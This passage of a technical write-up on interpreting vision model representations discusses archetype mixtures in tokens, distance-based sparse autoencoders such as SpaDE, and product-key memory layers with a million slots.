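One set might contain kinds of animals, another colours and a third textures. The token for a patch of a rabbit would then combine the archetypes "rabbit", "brown" and "fluffy". This is plausible because each attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. But transformers have other components that don't work this way, so the proposal remains a hypothesis.

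Even if it is correct, we can't identify the archetypes from the tokens alone. If we add the same vector to every animal archetype and subtract it from every colour archetype, every token stays the same. To find the real archetypes, we would need other evidence, for example from the attention heads that produce the mixtures.

### Matching by distance

If a concept is a point or a small region, a neuron that measures direction may be poorly suited to detecting it. A neuron with weights $w$, a bias and a ReLU responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, however far away it is. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that every sparse autoencoder design assumes something about the shape of concepts and will miss concepts that don't fit. An ordinary ReLU autoencoder works best if a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. A Top-K autoencoder uses the same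 number of neurons for every input, although some concepts may need more than others.

Their alternative, called SpaDE, compares distances:

$$z = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,\|x - w_1\|^2,\; \dots,\; -\lambda\,\|x - w_r\|^2\big).$$

Like softmax, sparsemax produces non-negative numbers that sum to 1, but it sets small ones to exactly zero. Suppose the squared distances to three neurons are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 1$, the activations are 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and with $\lambda = 10$ they are 1, 0 and 0. The number of active neurons therefore depends on their relative distances, whereas in Top-K it is fixed. In experiments that included DINOv2's representations of photographs, Hindupur and colleagues used SpaDE to find concepts that other designs had missed.

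The SDMLP already matches by distance, because its vectors have unit length. SpaDE doesn't need unit length, so it can also distinguish two tokens that point in the same direction but differ in length.

SpaDE's activations sum to 1, so apart from any bias, its reconstruction is a weighted average of its atoms. In Archetypal SAE, the atoms are themselves weighted averages of the data, but the activations can have any non-negative sum. Combining both constraints would make every reconstruction a weighted average of real tokens, as in classical archetypal analysis.

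### Large memory layers

The layers described so far have at most tens of thousands of neurons. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample et al., 2019) showed how a layer can have a million or more without comparing its input with each one. The layer splits its input into two halves and compares each half with its own list of half-addresses. With 1,000 half-addresses in each list, there are a million possible pairs, each with its own value vector, or *slot*. A pair's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so the layer can find the best pairs after 2,000 comparisons of half-length vectors.

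Lample and colleagues developed these layers for language models. There appears to be little published work on them in image models, and no detailed study of what individual slots store when such a layer processes images. DisParQ's bank resembles these layers in having separate addresses and values and activating only a few of them, but it has just 1,024 prototypes.

The slots might be harder to interpret than the same number of SDMLP neurons. Every slot shares each half of its address with 999 others, so training can't move one slot towards a group of frog photographs without also moving other slots. If such a layer activated 32 of a million slots for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, the average slot would learn from about 38 photographs. That is few enough for its value vector to store something quite specific, even if training can't fit its address to those photographs alone.
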